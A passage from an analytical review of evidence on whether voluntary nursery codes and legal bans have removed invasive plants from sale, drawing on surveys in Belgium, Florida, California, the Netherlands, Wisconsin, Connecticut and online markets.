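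Halford estimates that between 10% and 30% of the nursery professionals in the trade federations had joined, far below the 61% who had said they would. Part of the gap arises because the survey left 45 nurserymen out of the 61% figure. If all of them would have refused, the share willing to join falls to 37%. Some of the others did not join because they had never heard of the code. If the survey is right that 56% had heard of it, between about a fifth and a half of those people joined.

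The remaining gap probably exists because respondents to the questionnaire made only a hypothetical promise, with no particular list or date, whereas partners had to give up 28 named plants. Even that was easy to accept, because the negotiators had already left out the plants that growers valued most. Fewer growers would presumably have joined a code that included cherry laurel, which 48% of nurserymen considered economically important.

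Signing a code does not guarantee that a nursery will follow it. Up2Europe's summary credits the consensus list with removing 28 species from sale, but the sign-up figures show only that partners promised to withdraw them. Florida's growers made a similar promise, and many shops there kept selling the plants it covered.

### Surveys in other countries

In Britain, 46% of nursery retailers knew of the horticultural code four years after its introduction, according to a 2009 Defra report that Halford cites. This was well above the Bay Area figure, although the British code had no sign-up and no list of its own. EPPO's *Great Britain* records that officials intended to ask businesses what they had done to follow the code. The government also gave sellers a commercial reason to comply by requiring compliance in its standards for public purchases.

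Fairly wide awareness of the codes seems to have had little effect. The GB Horticulture PAP Working Group (2022), which drafted a government plan for reducing invasions from gardens, wrote that the British and European codes "appear to have had limited impact to date". This judgement carries some weight because the group included trade bodies for horticulture and aquatic plants. The group also cites a 2018 survey in which only 7% of the public had heard of Be Plant Wise, the campaign that promotes the code's advice.

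Australian nurseries reported much higher awareness of their trade's own campaign, Grow Me Instead, which distributes booklets on garden plants that escape and what to plant instead. In the *National Invasive Plants Survey* (Kachenko, 2010), 81% of respondents knew of the campaign, 58% had a booklet and 59% promoted alternatives. But the trade association ran the survey, and only about 12% of businesses responded. Respondents also seem to have rated themselves generously, since 90% described their attitude to managing weeds on site as adequate to excellent, but only 23% had a written plan for it. The association also examined nurseries' stock lists, which are better evidence of what they were growing.

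The Dutch agreement on water plants shows that a code can fail to reach sales staff. Verbrugge, van den Born and colleagues (2014) surveyed retail professionals for *Evaluating stakeholder awareness and involvement in risk prevention of aquatic invasive plant* and found that scarce information and sales staff's poor knowledge of the plant lists were major obstacles. Signatory organisations also complained of infrequent meetings and a lack of guidance. Customers needed good advice, because 2–3% of the aquarium keepers and water gardeners interviewed had deliberately put non-native plants into open water.

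Officials are much better informed about the codes than shops are. In EPPO's 2011 survey, only five of the 33 respondents had not heard of the European code. Most respondents worked for environment ministries or plant protection bodies, so the survey is a poor guide to awareness among garden centres.

Growers can also agree that invasive plants are a serious problem without suspecting that they grow any. EPPO's *The horticultural trade’s perceptions of invasive plants in Türkiye* (2026) describes interviews with nursery owners in Yalova, an important growing province. Of these owners, 70% had heard the term "invasive plant", but they associated it with weeds, not with the ornamental plants they produced.

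### What paid outreach bought

AlterIAS cost just over €1 million in total, or about €4,200 for each of the 243 nurserymen who joined. This figure is too high, because the money also paid for the surveys, a campaign in horticultural schools, two demonstration gardens and a 40-minute film. Counting only the €315,600 planned for the code itself gives roughly €1,300 each, which is probably too low, since the general campaign must have helped with recruitment. Both figures also leave out any benefit from the other partners.

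Either way, the campaign cost little compared with removing plants from the wild. The whole Belgian budget would have paid for rhododendron control on fewer than 2,000 hectares, at the £526 a hectare that British landowners reported in 2001. The campaign's value for money depends on how many invasive plants it kept out of gardens, which the surveys did not measure.

The surveys had no comparison group, such as a similar region without a campaign. This hardly matters for awareness of the code, because nurseries could not have heard of a new code unless somebody publicised it. It matters more for general knowledge of invasive plants, which may have grown anyway as the Belgian government prepared its import decree, and most for sales, since a nursery may drop a plant because demand has fallen or a law is coming.

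The campaign had much less success with customers. In 2010, 86% of the gardeners questioned said they would prefer to buy from nurseries that did not sell invasive plants, but in 2013 about three-quarters had still not heard of the code. Belgium began another campaign alongside its new code in June 2026. The Institute of Natural Sciences describes this campaign as aimed at both professionals and consumers. Repeating the 2013 questions would show how much awareness from the earlier campaign remained after its funding ran out.

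## Did plants on voluntary lists leave the shops?

Finding out whether nurseries have withdrawn the plants on a list requires a market survey, a check of what shops, catalogues or websites offer for sale. Few voluntary programmes have had one. Officials, volunteers or researchers surveyed the market in Florida, California, the Netherlands and Belgium, with results ranging from no detectable change in Florida to almost complete withdrawal in the Netherlands.

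### Florida's 45 plants

Florida's growers began their voluntary ban before the St. Louis workshop. The Florida Nurserymen and Growers Association announced it in 1999 with 11 plants, and in March 2001 its board voted unanimously to add 34 more. Reports from 2001, such as Lawn & Landscape's *FNGA Urges Florida Industry To Phase Out 34 Invasive Plants*, therefore give the number as 34, while later accounts give the combined total of 45.

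The association chose the plants with a group of Tampa Bay wholesale growers and the Florida Exotic Pest Plant Council, whose members include land managers and university staff. The state agriculture department oversaw the talks. The negotiators looked for plants that had established themselves in natural areas and were generally of little economic importance to the trade. The 45 plants included guava, castor bean, chinaberry and sword fern. State law already prohibited four of the 45. The association asked growers, landscapers and garden centres to stop propagating, selling and using the plants, but nobody had to sign anything.

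Another 14 plants remained in dispute because gardeners planted them widely and the trade thought them valuable. Wirth, Davis and Wilson (2004), in *Florida Nursery Sales and Economic Impacts of 14 Potentially Invasive Landscape Plant Species*, estimated sales of these plants at $45 million in 2001, or about 2.8% of all nursery sales in the state. A second figure, $59 million, also includes the effect of out-of-state sales on the rest of Florida's economy. Both figures are rough because only a fifth of the 5,674 nurseries approached replied, and large businesses were more likely to do so. Before correcting for this, the researchers had estimated sales at $95 million.

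The shrub lantana accounted for about $18 million of the $45 million, while Japanese honeysuckle brought in about $69,000 and supported one job. The trade could have given up honeysuckle at almost no cost, so its place among the disputed plants suggests that the negotiators were partly guessing at what each plant was worth. Wirth and colleagues warn that the totals are not the likely loss from a phase-out, since customers would probably buy something else.

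Caton (2005), in *Availability in Florida nurseries of invasive plants*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, looked up the 45 plants in a wholesale catalogue before and after the 2001 announcement. The catalogue offered 18 of them in 1999 and 18 in 2004. The number of dealers selling at least one of them rose from 76 to 81. An internet search in 2004 found another eight species, bringing the total offered by Florida dealers to 26 of the 45, or 58%. There was no earlier internet search, so the 58% doesn't show whether the number had fallen.

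Caton also stressed that the number of association members selling listed plants had nearly doubled, from 26 to 47, but the way he checked membership makes this finding less reliable. He checked every dealer's membership in 2004–05, even for dealers in the 1999 catalogue, so a member that sold listed plants in 1999 and later closed or left the association would have been counted as a non-member. The number of non-members selling listed plants fell from 50 to 34 over the same period, which is what this misclassification would produce.

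The count of all dealers avoids that problem but has two others. Caton used one edition of the catalogue for 1999 and the editions from April to October for 2004, so a nursery that advertised a plant briefly was more likely to be counted in 2004. Because the association announced its first 11 plants in 1999, some nurseries may also have dropped them before the baseline catalogue came out. Together, these problems could hide a modest decline, but probably not a large one.

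Only 19 dealers sold listed plants in both years. About three-quarters of the 1999 sellers had stopped advertising them by 2004, and 62 other dealers had started. Some of those who stopped may have done so because of the list, in which case the newcomers were free riders, but ordinary turnover among advertisers would produce the same pattern. Caton could not tell whether the list had influenced them, because there is no public record of decisions not to sell a plant.

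The catalogue had about 1,100 advertisers, while Florida licensed about 17,500 nurseries and dealers. The catalogue also did not cover the chain stores where many people buy their plants. Caton therefore thought he had underestimated how widely the plants were available.

Caton gave two main reasons for the poor result. The association had publicised the list mostly in 2001, through press releases and two magazine articles, and perhaps only half the state's dealers were members. Dealers also had no reward for complying and no penalty for refusing. The association did not collect information on what its members sold and had never assessed the programme. He suggested certifying nurseries that complied, or else publishing the names of those that did not and suspending their membership. Florida's programme was closer to a request than a code, so its failure is weak evidence of what a signed and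 monitored agreement could do.

### California's shop surveys

PlantRight, a Californian campaign, has much better data. The non-profit Sustainable Conservation set it up with the nursery trade in 2005, and a committee of businesses, scientists, officials and conservation groups guides it. By 2010 its list had 19 plants.

The campaign measures its results by sending volunteers into a random sample of shops. Most are Master Gardeners, whom the University of California trains to advise the public. According to the UC Master Gardener Program's *PlantRight*, each volunteer watches a training video, passes a quiz and records any listed plants in the shop, which takes about two and a half hours in all. In 2011 they also photographed plants and labels so that PlantRight could verify their findings. Volunteers record only whether a plant is on sale, not how many the shop stocks.

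The results in PlantRight's *Spring Nursery Survey 2021* (2021) show a steady decline:

| Share of shops selling | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plant from the original list | 17% | 12% | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| A plant added later | 40% | 30% | 27% | 24% | 19% |
| Any listed plant | 44% | 35% | 31% | 29% | 20% |

The starting figure of 44% is largely due to a change in the list. PlantRight's *Spring Retail Nursery Survey* (2011) had found listed plants in 30% of 226 shops. In 2014 the campaign added Mexican feathergrass, a popular ornamental grass that 39% of nurseries were selling, so the rise from 30% to 44% doesn't mean that shops had got worse. The separate figures for plants already on the list and for those newly added are more useful, and both fell by at least half between 2014 and 2021.

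Sustainable Conservation's *Invasive-Plants Campaign Caps Off a Successful Career with a New Home* makes a bigger claim, that the share of shops selling at least one invasive plant fell from 75% to around 10%. The surveys of 2010 to 2012 found shares far below 75%. The 2010 survey found listed plants in 16 of 73 nurseries, or 22%. PlantRight (2010) described it as the largest nursery survey ever attempted, so any earlier baseline must have come from fewer shops. The 10% seems to cover only the original plants. The series from 2014 shows less impressive results but is more trustworthy.

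Stephanie Falzone, then PlantRight's project manager, told Garden Center magazine that a plant becomes eligible for removal from the list once fewer than 1% of nurseries have sold it for three years in a row. Removing such a plant would lower the headline figure by less than one percentage point, so the rule does not explain the decline. But volunteers stop looking for a plant once it is removed, and would miss its return. The retailers' pledge covers only listed plants, so a shop could presumably start selling a removed one again without breaking the pledge.

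The campaign now counts retirements among its successes, and PlantRight's *What is an invasive plant?* says it helped remove more than a dozen highly invasive plants from shops. But in 2011 the volunteers could not find eight of the 19 listed plants in any of the 226 shops. Either the campaign had removed those eight in its first six years, or hardly anyone had been selling them.

### The pledge and the big chains

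A retailer joins the programme by accepting PlantRight's *Retail Partner Agreement* online. The retailer promises not to sell plants that PlantRight lists as invasive in its region, to tell its suppliers about this policy, and to have the staff who choose its stock take a course of less than half an hour. In return it gets free training, publicity, suggestions for substitutes and, usually, 15 months' notice before it must drop a newly listed plant. Falzone said that the pledge, unlike the Belgian code, automatically covers plants added to the list later.

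The agreement has no penalties, and PlantRight keeps the names of surveyed shops secret, so customers can't find out which partners have broken the pledge.

Falzone counted 23 partners with 379 shops, most of them branches of the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's. These were only about one in nine of California's plant shops. But large chain stores make nearly 70% of the state's consumer plant sales, according to Sustainable Conservation, so a few head offices could change what most customers saw.

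The surveys show how different the chains were from everybody else:

| Shops selling a listed plant | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-box stores | 6% of 123 | 3% of 160 | 0% of 68 |
| Small chains | 26% of 19 | 48% of 25 | 47% of 17 |
| Independent shops | 51% of 160 | 53% of 146 | 30% of 105 |

Sustainable Conservation's *One California* reports that 43% of big-box stores sold a listed plant in 2014. The share for all shops that year was 44%, so about 45% of the other shops must have sold one too. By 2017 the share was down to 3% for big-box stores, but it was about 52% for small chains and independents together. All of the decline up to 2017 therefore came from the big-box stores.

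Independent shops are the nearest thing California has to a control group. If feathergrass had gone out of fashion, or if bad publicity had put gardeners off, these shops should have dropped it too. The comparison is imperfect because the chains were different from the start. In 2011 only 9% of big-box stores sold a listed plant, compared with 39% of small and independent shops. Chains also buy centrally, and a buyer may have dropped feathergrass for reasons unrelated to the pledge. Still, a fall of 40 percentage points in three years, only in the group that included most of the partners, is good evidence that the pledge worked.

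The fall among independents from 53% to 30% is harder to explain, because it is too large to be sampling error and few of these shops had signed anything. One explanation comes from Chris Zanobini, who heads the growers' and retailers' association. In the same magazine interview, he describes a trickle-down effect in which growers stop producing a plant when their customers no longer want it. If the largest customers stopped ordering feathergrass around 2015, growers would have cut production over the next few years and independents would have found it harder to buy. This would fit the delay, but so would a change in taste or unusual stock in the spring of 2021, during the pandemic. These explanations are hard to separate because PlantRight did no surveys between 2017 and 2021, and nobody surveyed another state in the same way.

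The 2021 figure of 20% probably understates the improvement. Big-box stores made up 48% of the sample in 2017 but only 36% in 2021. With the 2017 mix of shops, the 2021 figure would have been about 17%. Sales matter more than the number of shops. If big-box stores make 70% of sales, and shops of each type are of similar size, the shops with a listed plant in stock accounted for about 44% of consumer plant sales in 2014, 18% in 2017 and 10% in 2021. Most of those sales would have been of other plants, but these shares roughly indicate how many customers could still have bought an invasive one.

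These 2021 figures appear to be the latest. Simmons (2022) still used them in slides for a California Invasive Plant Council symposium at the end of 2022. The UC Master Gardener Program scheduled another survey for 22 June to 17 July 2026, with money from a nursery trade foundation. Comparing its results with those of earlier surveys will need care, because the earlier surveys took place in spring and shops stock different plants in July. Sustainable Conservation has handed PlantRight over to Plant California Alliance, Zanobini's trade association, so the trade is now responsible for the survey of its own shops, although volunteers do the counting.

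### Dutch shops before and after the agreement

The Dutch agreement on water plants produced the largest fall of the four. In 2010, before signatories had to withdraw the plants, inspectors found an average of 0.72 batches of banned plants per shop. Verbrugge and colleagues report that the average was 0.03 in 2011 and 2012. These averages amount to about 96 batches in the 133 shops visited in 2010, and five or six in the 107 shops visited in 2011 and the 76 visited in 2012. The researchers did no statistical test, but a change this large is very unlikely to be chance.

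The text of the agreement, the Dutch Ministry of Agriculture's *Convenant waterplanten*, helps explain why shops took it seriously. The trade associations signed it on behalf of their members, so nobody had to recruit shops one at a time. Government inspectors were to visit businesses every year and report to an annual meeting of the signatories. A five-member panel, with two members chosen by the minister, would make binding rulings on disputes. Signatories had to give a year's notice to leave, counted from the next annual meeting, whereas Belgian partners could leave at once.

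Several things besides the agreement could have contributed to the fall. Floating pennywort, one of the plants banned under the agreement, was already illegal. Shops that expected an inspector may have removed the plants beforehand, although this would still count as an effect of the agreement if they kept them off sale for the rest of the year. The shops visited in 2012 may also have differed from those visited in 2010. Johan van Valkenburg, who co-wrote the study, worked for the plant protection service that helped to run the agreement, so an independent check would be useful. EU law cannot directly explain the change, because the first EU bans on invasive plants took effect only in 2016.

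A comparison within the programme also supports the view that the agreement had an effect. Plants that could stay on sale with a warning label were in the same shops as the withdrawn plants, and the public campaign covered both groups. If public concern alone had caused the withdrawals, it should have reduced sales of the labelled plants too, but several of them remained widely available. Verbrugge and colleagues also found problems with the labels. Shops evidently found it easier to remove a plant than to keep selling it with the right warning.

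The plants that stayed on sale were also worth more to the growers. When the EU later banned two of them, water hyacinth and fanwort, FloralDaily's *Dutch growers frustrated by absurd European ban* described growers losing part of their livelihood. The Dutch result was therefore excellent for a handful of plants the trade did not mind losing and poor for the rest.

Any effect the Dutch agreement had may not have lasted. The shop counts end in 2012. In a report for the Dutch inspectorate, *Risico’s van de sierteeltketen als introductieroute voor invasieve exoten*, Pieters, Hoppenreijs and colleagues (2018) cite a 2013 evaluation that found work under the agreement had stagnated, and add that EU law had superseded part of it. They thought the agreement could still be useful for at least six kinds of water plant, including pigmyweed. In June 2026 the Dutch agriculture minister, Van Essen (2026),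 told parliament that sellers were still offering water plants known to become invasive in some conditions.

### Wrong names in Belgian water-garden centres

AlterIAS did not check whether Belgian shops had withdrawn the listed plants, but two biologists later visited some shops to find out. *Mislabelling may explain why some prohibited invasive aquatic plants are still being sold in Belgium* (Van den Neucker and Scheers, 2022) covers 11 garden centres that specialised in water gardening, chosen at random from 21 found online. The biologists visited five in 2016–17 and ten in 2020, including four they had visited before. They photographed every plant and its label, and bought some of the plants that were difficult to identify.

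In 2016–17 they found five plants from the Belgian consensus list. Four were still on sale in 2020. So were three plants that EU law had banned by then. At least six of these seven had the wrong name or an outdated one on the label:

| Plant on sale in 2020 | Name on the label | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand pigmyweed (*Crassula helmsii*) | *Crassula recurva*, a synonym | Consensus list |
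| Brazilian waterweed (*Egeria densa*) | *Elodea densa*, a synonym | Consensus list |
| A monkeyflower (*Erythranthe guttata*) | *Mimulus luteus*, a different species | Consensus list |
| A sedge (*Cyperus eragrostis*) | *Cyperus alternifolius*, a different species | Consensus list |
| Giant salvinia (*Salvinia molesta*) | *Salvinia natans*, a different species | Banned in the EU |
| Giant rhubarb (*Gunnera tinctoria*) | *Gunnera manicata*, a different species | Banned in the EU |

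The exception was fanwort, so confusion over names cannot excuse every sale.

Of the 285 kinds of plant on sale, 118 (41%) had errors in the names on their labels. Most of these were misspellings or outdated names, and only 13 plants were misidentified. Van den Neucker and Scheers saw no sign of deliberate deception, since most of the wrongly labelled plants were legal.

However, all five of the consensus-list plants found in the two surveys had wrong or outdated names. If naming errors occurred at random, at a rate of 41%, the chance of this would be about one in 86. The code itself could produce this pattern without any dishonesty, because a shop owner who checks the stock against a list will remove pigmyweed labelled *Crassula helmsii* but miss it if it is labelled *Crassula recurva*. A dishonest supplier would produce the same pattern, but in either case the code's rule on correct identification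 had plainly failed in these shops.

Six of the eight aquatic plants on the consensus list were no longer for sale in 2020, including floating pennywort and parrot's feather. EU law covered all six by then. Only the code covered the two still on sale, pigmyweed and Brazilian waterweed. The law may therefore be the main reason the six disappeared, although the survey began too late to show which plants had gone before the EU acted.

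The study has other limits. It covered only eleven shops, though these were half of the specialist centres the researchers could find. The researchers did not know whether any of the shops had joined the code, so they could measure the code's effect on the market but not whether its partners kept their promises.

Some plants reached customers without being for sale. In 2020 the banned curly waterweed was growing in the display trays of two centres that did not sell it. Least duckweed, an invasive floating plant that partners were supposed to warn customers about, was in the trays at nine of the ten centres. Such plants can stick to a pot when a customer lifts it out of the water.

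One Dutch producer supplied four of the five centres in the first survey and nine of the ten in the second. The Dutch agreement banned only deliveries to consumers in the Netherlands, so it would not have stopped a grower from exporting pigmyweed to Belgium. Wrong names were a problem in the Netherlands too. After the Spanish authorities complained about online sales, Dutch inspectors visited growers and traders to look for giant salvinia, a floating fern that nobody in the Netherlands was selling under its proper name. EPPO's *Inspections for regulated aquatic plants in the Netherlands* (2023) reports that some of the suspect plants were a permitted relative and others were the banned species. One production site had to destroy 500,000 plants.

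These findings also cast doubt on surveys that rely on catalogues. Caton searched for plants by name in Florida, so he would have missed any that nurseries sold under a different name. This should not have affected his comparison of 1999 and 2004 much if names were equally inaccurate in both years, but it is another reason to think he undercounted.

### Why some lists worked better

A plant's low commercial value makes it easier to put on a voluntary list, as the Belgian negotiations showed, but doesn't ensure that anyone will stop selling it. Low value may explain the good result of the Dutch agreement. Florida's negotiators also chose plants of little value, yet dealers went on selling them. In California, the big chains stopped selling Mexican feathergrass even though two-fifths of the state's nurseries stocked it.

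Regular checks are a more promising explanation. The Dutch and Californian programmes had them nearly every year at first, while the organisers in Florida and Belgium had none. Hulme and colleagues would expect this pattern, but the public disclosure they also call for seems to have mattered less. Home Depot and Lowe's stopped selling the plants even though PlantRight never named a shop. PlantRight knew where the volunteers had found listed plants, and that may have been enough to persuade companies with a reputation to protect.

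Checks alone did little, though. Volunteers surveyed California's independent shops in the same way as the chains, and those shops were no less likely to sell a listed plant in 2017 than in 2014. The chains, unlike the independents, had made a specific promise, and their head offices could carry it out in hundreds of branches at once. The Dutch associations similarly committed their members as a group. Florida's association made a request to more than 2,000 members but could not follow it up. The voluntary approach seems to work best where a few organisations control most sales and each has agreed to withdraw named plants.

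On that reasoning, Belgium's water-garden trade should have been an easy case, because one company supplied nearly every shop. But AlterIAS recruited businesses one by one within Belgium, and the supplier was in the Netherlands. Van den Neucker and Scheers point out that telling the few producers about their wrong labels would take little effort. Correct labels would at least let shop owners who wanted to follow the code see which plants to send back.

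## Do legal bans work better?

A legal ban applies to every shop, including the independents where volunteers still found most of California's listed plants in 2021. It is harder to tell whether bans stop the sales. Researchers have surveyed the market across the United States, and in Connecticut and Wisconsin, but mostly after the bans had begun. Their counts are fairly good evidence of how many sellers break the law, but much weaker evidence of how many would have sold the plants without it.

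### A search of the American market

*Invaders for sale* (Beaury, Patrick and Bradley, 2021) covers 1,285 plants listed as invasive or noxious in the lower 48 US states. State or federal law regulated 688 of them. The other 597 came from the Invasive Plant Atlas, a reference list with no legal force. Between August 2017 and December 2019, the researchers searched for each plant once, reading the first three pages of Google results for its scientific and common names and checking a University of Minnesota database of nursery catalogues. They counted a plant as available if at least one vendor offered it.

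The search found 778 of the plants (61%) on sale from 1,330 vendors, with more than 15,000 offers between them. About four-fifths of the vendors were nurseries with premises, but eBay offered the most species (281). Of the nursery offers found through Google, only 4% came with a warning that the plant was a problem.

Half of the regulated plants were on sale, compared with 73% of the unregulated ones. The regulated group includes 98 federal noxious weeds, which nobody may grow or sell anywhere in the country. Separating those from the plants that only states regulate gives three groups:

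| Legal status | Plants searched | On sale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 597 | 435 | 73% |
| Regulated by states only | 590 | 323 | 55% |
| Banned federally | 98 | 20 | 20% |

The groups contain different kinds of plant, so the difference between them may not show that stricter laws keep plants off sale, although Beaury and colleagues take it as a sign that regulation works. Some states drew up their lists mainly for farmers, and a weed that arrived in contaminated crop seed would not be in a nursery catalogue with or without a law. An earlier study had traced how 916 of the 1,285 plants reached the country. It found that 434 were brought in deliberately, for uses such as ornamentals, aquarium plants, forage and timber, and 360 of these (83%) were still on sale. So of the 507 plants that no vendor offered, only 74 were known to have arrived through trade, and most of the others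 had probably never been for sale.

A fairer test would use only the 434 plants with a history in trade and compare how often the regulated and unregulated ones were on sale. Beaury and colleagues do not report that split. Counting vendors would also help, because under their definition a ban that cut the number of sellers from 100 to one would look like a complete failure.

The location of the sellers seems more encouraging, since 93% of the 5,539 offers of regulated plants came from outside the states that regulated them. In *Invaders for Sale* (2021), a news item about the study from the research centre NE CASC, Beaury says states are "generally doing a good job limiting sales of their own regulated plants".

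The 93% should, however, be compared with the share expected if bans had no effect. Chinese silvergrass, a tall ornamental grass, was on sale from 140 vendors in 37 states, and only Connecticut regulated it. Even if every nursery in Connecticut had ignored the law, nearly all the offers would still have come from other states. If the typical offer was for a plant regulated in three or four of the 48 states, and vendors were spread evenly, about 7% of offers would come from inside the regulating states even if the bans had no effect. The researchers found the same share.

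Comparing the same plant across states avoids this problem. Vendors offered Japanese barberry in three of the nine states that regulated it (33%) and in 25 of the other 39 (64%). This gap is consistent with regulation reducing availability, but one that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Glossy buckthorn, another shrub, was on sale in six of the ten states that regulated it.

The other 7% of offers, 382 in all, came from 232 vendors in 34 states and covered 146 species. They were most common in Wisconsin, Ohio and Oregon. Some may have been legal. Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources let nurseries keep selling many newly restricted shrubs for up to five years after May 2015, a period that covers the whole search. Ohio adopted its rules in 2018 and gave growers of one popular tree until 2023 to comply.

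A gardener in a state with a ban can also order from a nursery in a state without one. Only 16% of the nursery offers on Google named any state to which the vendor would not ship. In 856 cases, a regulated plant was on sale just across the border from a state that regulated it. Beaury and colleagues therefore recommend regional lists, which would spare nurseries from tracking each state's separate rules. The best test of such a list would be to count the sellers of each plant before and after the list took effect, both in the region and in a similar one without a ban.

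### Wisconsin's shops and the friendly visit

Wisconsin's invasive species rule took effect in the autumn of 2009. The state agriculture department wrote to licensed nurseries about it, but not to unlicensed nurseries or to pet shops, which sell aquarium plants. County coordinators contacted some retailers. In 2012 a state research team began checking what all these businesses stocked.

Later papers have cited this work loosely. Hulme and colleagues cite the team's 2015 article, by Daniel Oele and others, for the statement that fewer than half of more than 1,000 nurseries complied with the rules. The team's own presentations describe a smaller survey with better results. Staff made 297 unannounced, anonymous store visits in 2012. According to Schreck and Wagner's *Invasive Aquatic Plants in Trade*, 165 of the stores displayed aquatic plants, and 39.4% of those were selling a regulated species.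 The other 60% or so were complying, or at least had nothing illegal in stock that day. The figure of 1,000 may come from the questionnaires the team mailed, 583 in 2012 and 525 in 2013.

The letter to licensed nurseries seems to have made no difference. Regulated plants were on sale in 38.8% of licensed nurseries and 33.3% of unlicensed ones, a gap too small to be meaningful. Parrot's feather, a pond plant that Wisconsin prohibits outright, was in 27% of nursery stores, compared with 62% for water hyacinth, which was still legal. But as with the national figures, the prohibited plant may have been less popular even before the ban.

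Ignorance of the law explains more of these sales than defiance does. When the team compared its store visits with the questionnaires, 22% of stores were selling regulated plants and had reported doing so. Another 8% were selling them but had said they were not. An owner who tells a state survey that he stocks a banned plant probably does not know about the ban.

In the summer of 2012, the team mailed 584 retailers a letter, a summary of the rules and a picture guide. Staff also visited about 100 shops, mainly those that were selling regulated plants or planned to, and made clear that the visits were not for enforcement. They made another 146 visits the next year. Watermolen's *Outreach to Nurseries Regarding Ch. NR 40, Wis. Admin. Code* reports that 33% of stores sold regulated plants in 2012 and 30% in 2013, apparently using a different count of stores from Schreck and Wagner's. With 146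 visits in the second year, the three-point drop could easily be chance. Shops that had been visited did no better than those that had only received the letter.

The design makes it hard to tell what would have happened without any intervention. The team had mailed the material to every retailer it knew of, and it chose the 20 control shops because they already complied. Still, if personal visits had a large effect, the second survey should have shown some sign of it.

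Watermolen offers the likely explanation that retailers may have expected few repercussions. Bartkowiak, in *How Are We Attempting To Control Invasives In The Marketplace*, describes the state's policy as "stepped enforcement", which starts with education and ends, several steps later, in a citation and a fee. Most businesses complied quickly once staff notified them of the regulations. But someone had to find the plants first and then return, because aquarium shops turn over their stock within weeks.

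Under a voluntary pledge, California's big chains had nearly stopped selling listed plants by 2017. The comparison is rough because the pledge and the ban covered different plants. But the pledge, which head office meant to keep and volunteers checked every spring, seems to have had more effect than a ban the state backed mainly with letters and friendly visits.

How officials explain the rules may matter too. *Ornamental horticulture in Southern Africa* quotes a plant trade worker in Zimbabwe who had no intention of reading the thick book on invasive plants and nematodes that the agricultural authorities had given her. She wanted one page with pictures of the ten worst plants and what to grow instead.

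### Connecticut's ban and the Dutch agreement

Connecticut's legislature set up an invasive plants council in 2003, with seats for scientists, state agencies, non-profit groups and the nursery trade. According to the State of Connecticut, a 2004 act set out the penalties for importing, selling or possessing a banned plant. The banned plants included 20 water and wetland species.

June-Wells, Vossbrinck and colleagues (2012), in *The aquarium trade*, checked whether pet and aquarium shops obeyed plant bans. They found banned plants in eight of 23 shops (35%) in 2008 and in 14 of 47 (30%) in 2010. They bought any plant that looked like a banned species and took it to the laboratory to identify it. In the second survey, they also sequenced the plant's DNA when they could not identify it by appearance.

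Parrot's feather was on sale in two of the 23 shops in 2008 and one of the 47 in 2010. Conservation Evidence's *Parrot's feather*, a digest of research for conservation managers, uses these numbers as evidence on sales bans and rates laws and codes together as "likely to be beneficial". The numbers cannot show that the ban reduced sales, because both surveys came several years after it began and the second covered different shops. Only three shops sold the plant across both surveys, which is too few to show a trend, since a fall like this would happen by chance about one time in four. In 2010, another five shops were selling plants of the same genus that even DNA testing could not identify to species.

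Banned water plants turned up in more Connecticut shops than withdrawn ones did in Dutch shops under a voluntary agreement, largely because the two lists covered different plants. After the Dutch agreement took effect, inspectors found 0.03 batches of withdrawn plants per shop, so at most 3% of shops can have had one, compared with 30% in Connecticut. Fanwort and Brazilian waterweed accounted for nearly all the illegal sales in Connecticut, but the Dutch growers had kept both on sale. Among Connecticut's banned plants that the Dutch had also withdrawn, June-Wells and colleagues found only parrot's feather and a related milfoil in 2010, each in one of 47 shops. At most about 4% of the Connecticut shops therefore sold a plant on both lists, leaving aside the plants they could not identify.

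For plants that sellers did not much value, then, the ban and the voluntary agreement had about the same result. Connecticut's law also covered two popular aquarium plants that no voluntary list in the Netherlands had managed to get withdrawn, and many shops kept selling them. Only about a fifth of the shops stocked fanwort, though, and nobody knows how many would have stocked it without the law.

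As in California, chains in Connecticut complied better than independents. Of 29 chain stores, 7% sold banned plants, compared with 56% of 27 independents. The same qualities apparently help chains keep voluntary promises and obey laws. Independent shops have to rely on their wholesalers' labels, and half of the Brazilian waterweed was mislabelled, much like the pond plants in Belgian water-garden centres. When the researchers returned in 2011 with identification guides, some dealers said that the state should stop wholesalers from supplying the plants. Many of those wholesalers were in other states, where Connecticut's law did not apply.

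### Banned plants on the internet

Nursery inspections don't reach private individuals who sell plants on classifieds sites. For *Weed wide web*, Maher, Stringham and colleagues used software to collect advertisements from one such site in Australia over 12 months. The European Commission reports in a note on the study that 1,415 of some 10,000 advertisements offered invasive plants and that 411 of these were illegal in the state or territory concerned. According to an article about the research in The Conversation, 155 species of officially declared weeds were advertised on the site. Prickly pear cacti and water plants were the most common.

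According to EPPO's summary, prohibition influenced neither the quantity of plants traded nor their price. If sellers had worried about being caught, they should have offered fewer banned plants or charged more for them. This is the most discouraging result in the research on bans, although it comes from comparing different plants at one time, not from following any plant through a change in the law. States tend to ban plants that grow and multiply easily, and gardeners have more of those to spare and will sell them cheaply, which could hide a real effect of the ban. We also can't infer much about garden centres from a classifieds site, because garden centres have a business to lose.

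Warning sellers by mail costs very little and helps a little. Jensen, presenting a project on internet sales around the Great Lakes, reports that 53% of the websites surveyed in 2014 would ship invasive water plants or animals to the region without any stated restriction. The following July, the project contacted 162 sellers. Eleven wrote back, and 27 (about one in six) changed something on their sites.

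Sellers can also evade bans. *Effect of the Internet Commerce on Dispersal Modes of Invasive Alien Species* reports that online sales continued in Poland after legal restrictions began in 2012, and suggests that sellers get round the rules by misspelling a plant's name or using an old folk name that is not on the police's list. The evidence for this evasion was unpublished at the time, but the claim is plausible.

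Regulators would probably achieve more by targeting websites than individual sellers. eBay alone offered 281 of the American plants, so blocking a list of names there could remove more offers than years of letters to sellers. Home Depot and Lowe's had similar reach in California. Beaury said that some regulators had already followed up with growers her study found selling invasive plants.

### How Britain's fifteen plants became five

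Enforcement matters only for the plants that a government is willing to ban. The British government proposed banning 15 in 2007 and settled on five, all aquatic: water fern, New Zealand pigmyweed, parrot's feather, floating pennywort and water primrose. It did not ban them in England until 2014.

Hulme and colleagues chart how many ten-kilometre squares of Britain each of the 15 species occupies. For some species, the chart supports the trade's argument that a ban would come too late. Japanese knotweed, *Rhododendron ponticum* and Himalayan balsam are the most widespread, and all three came off the list.

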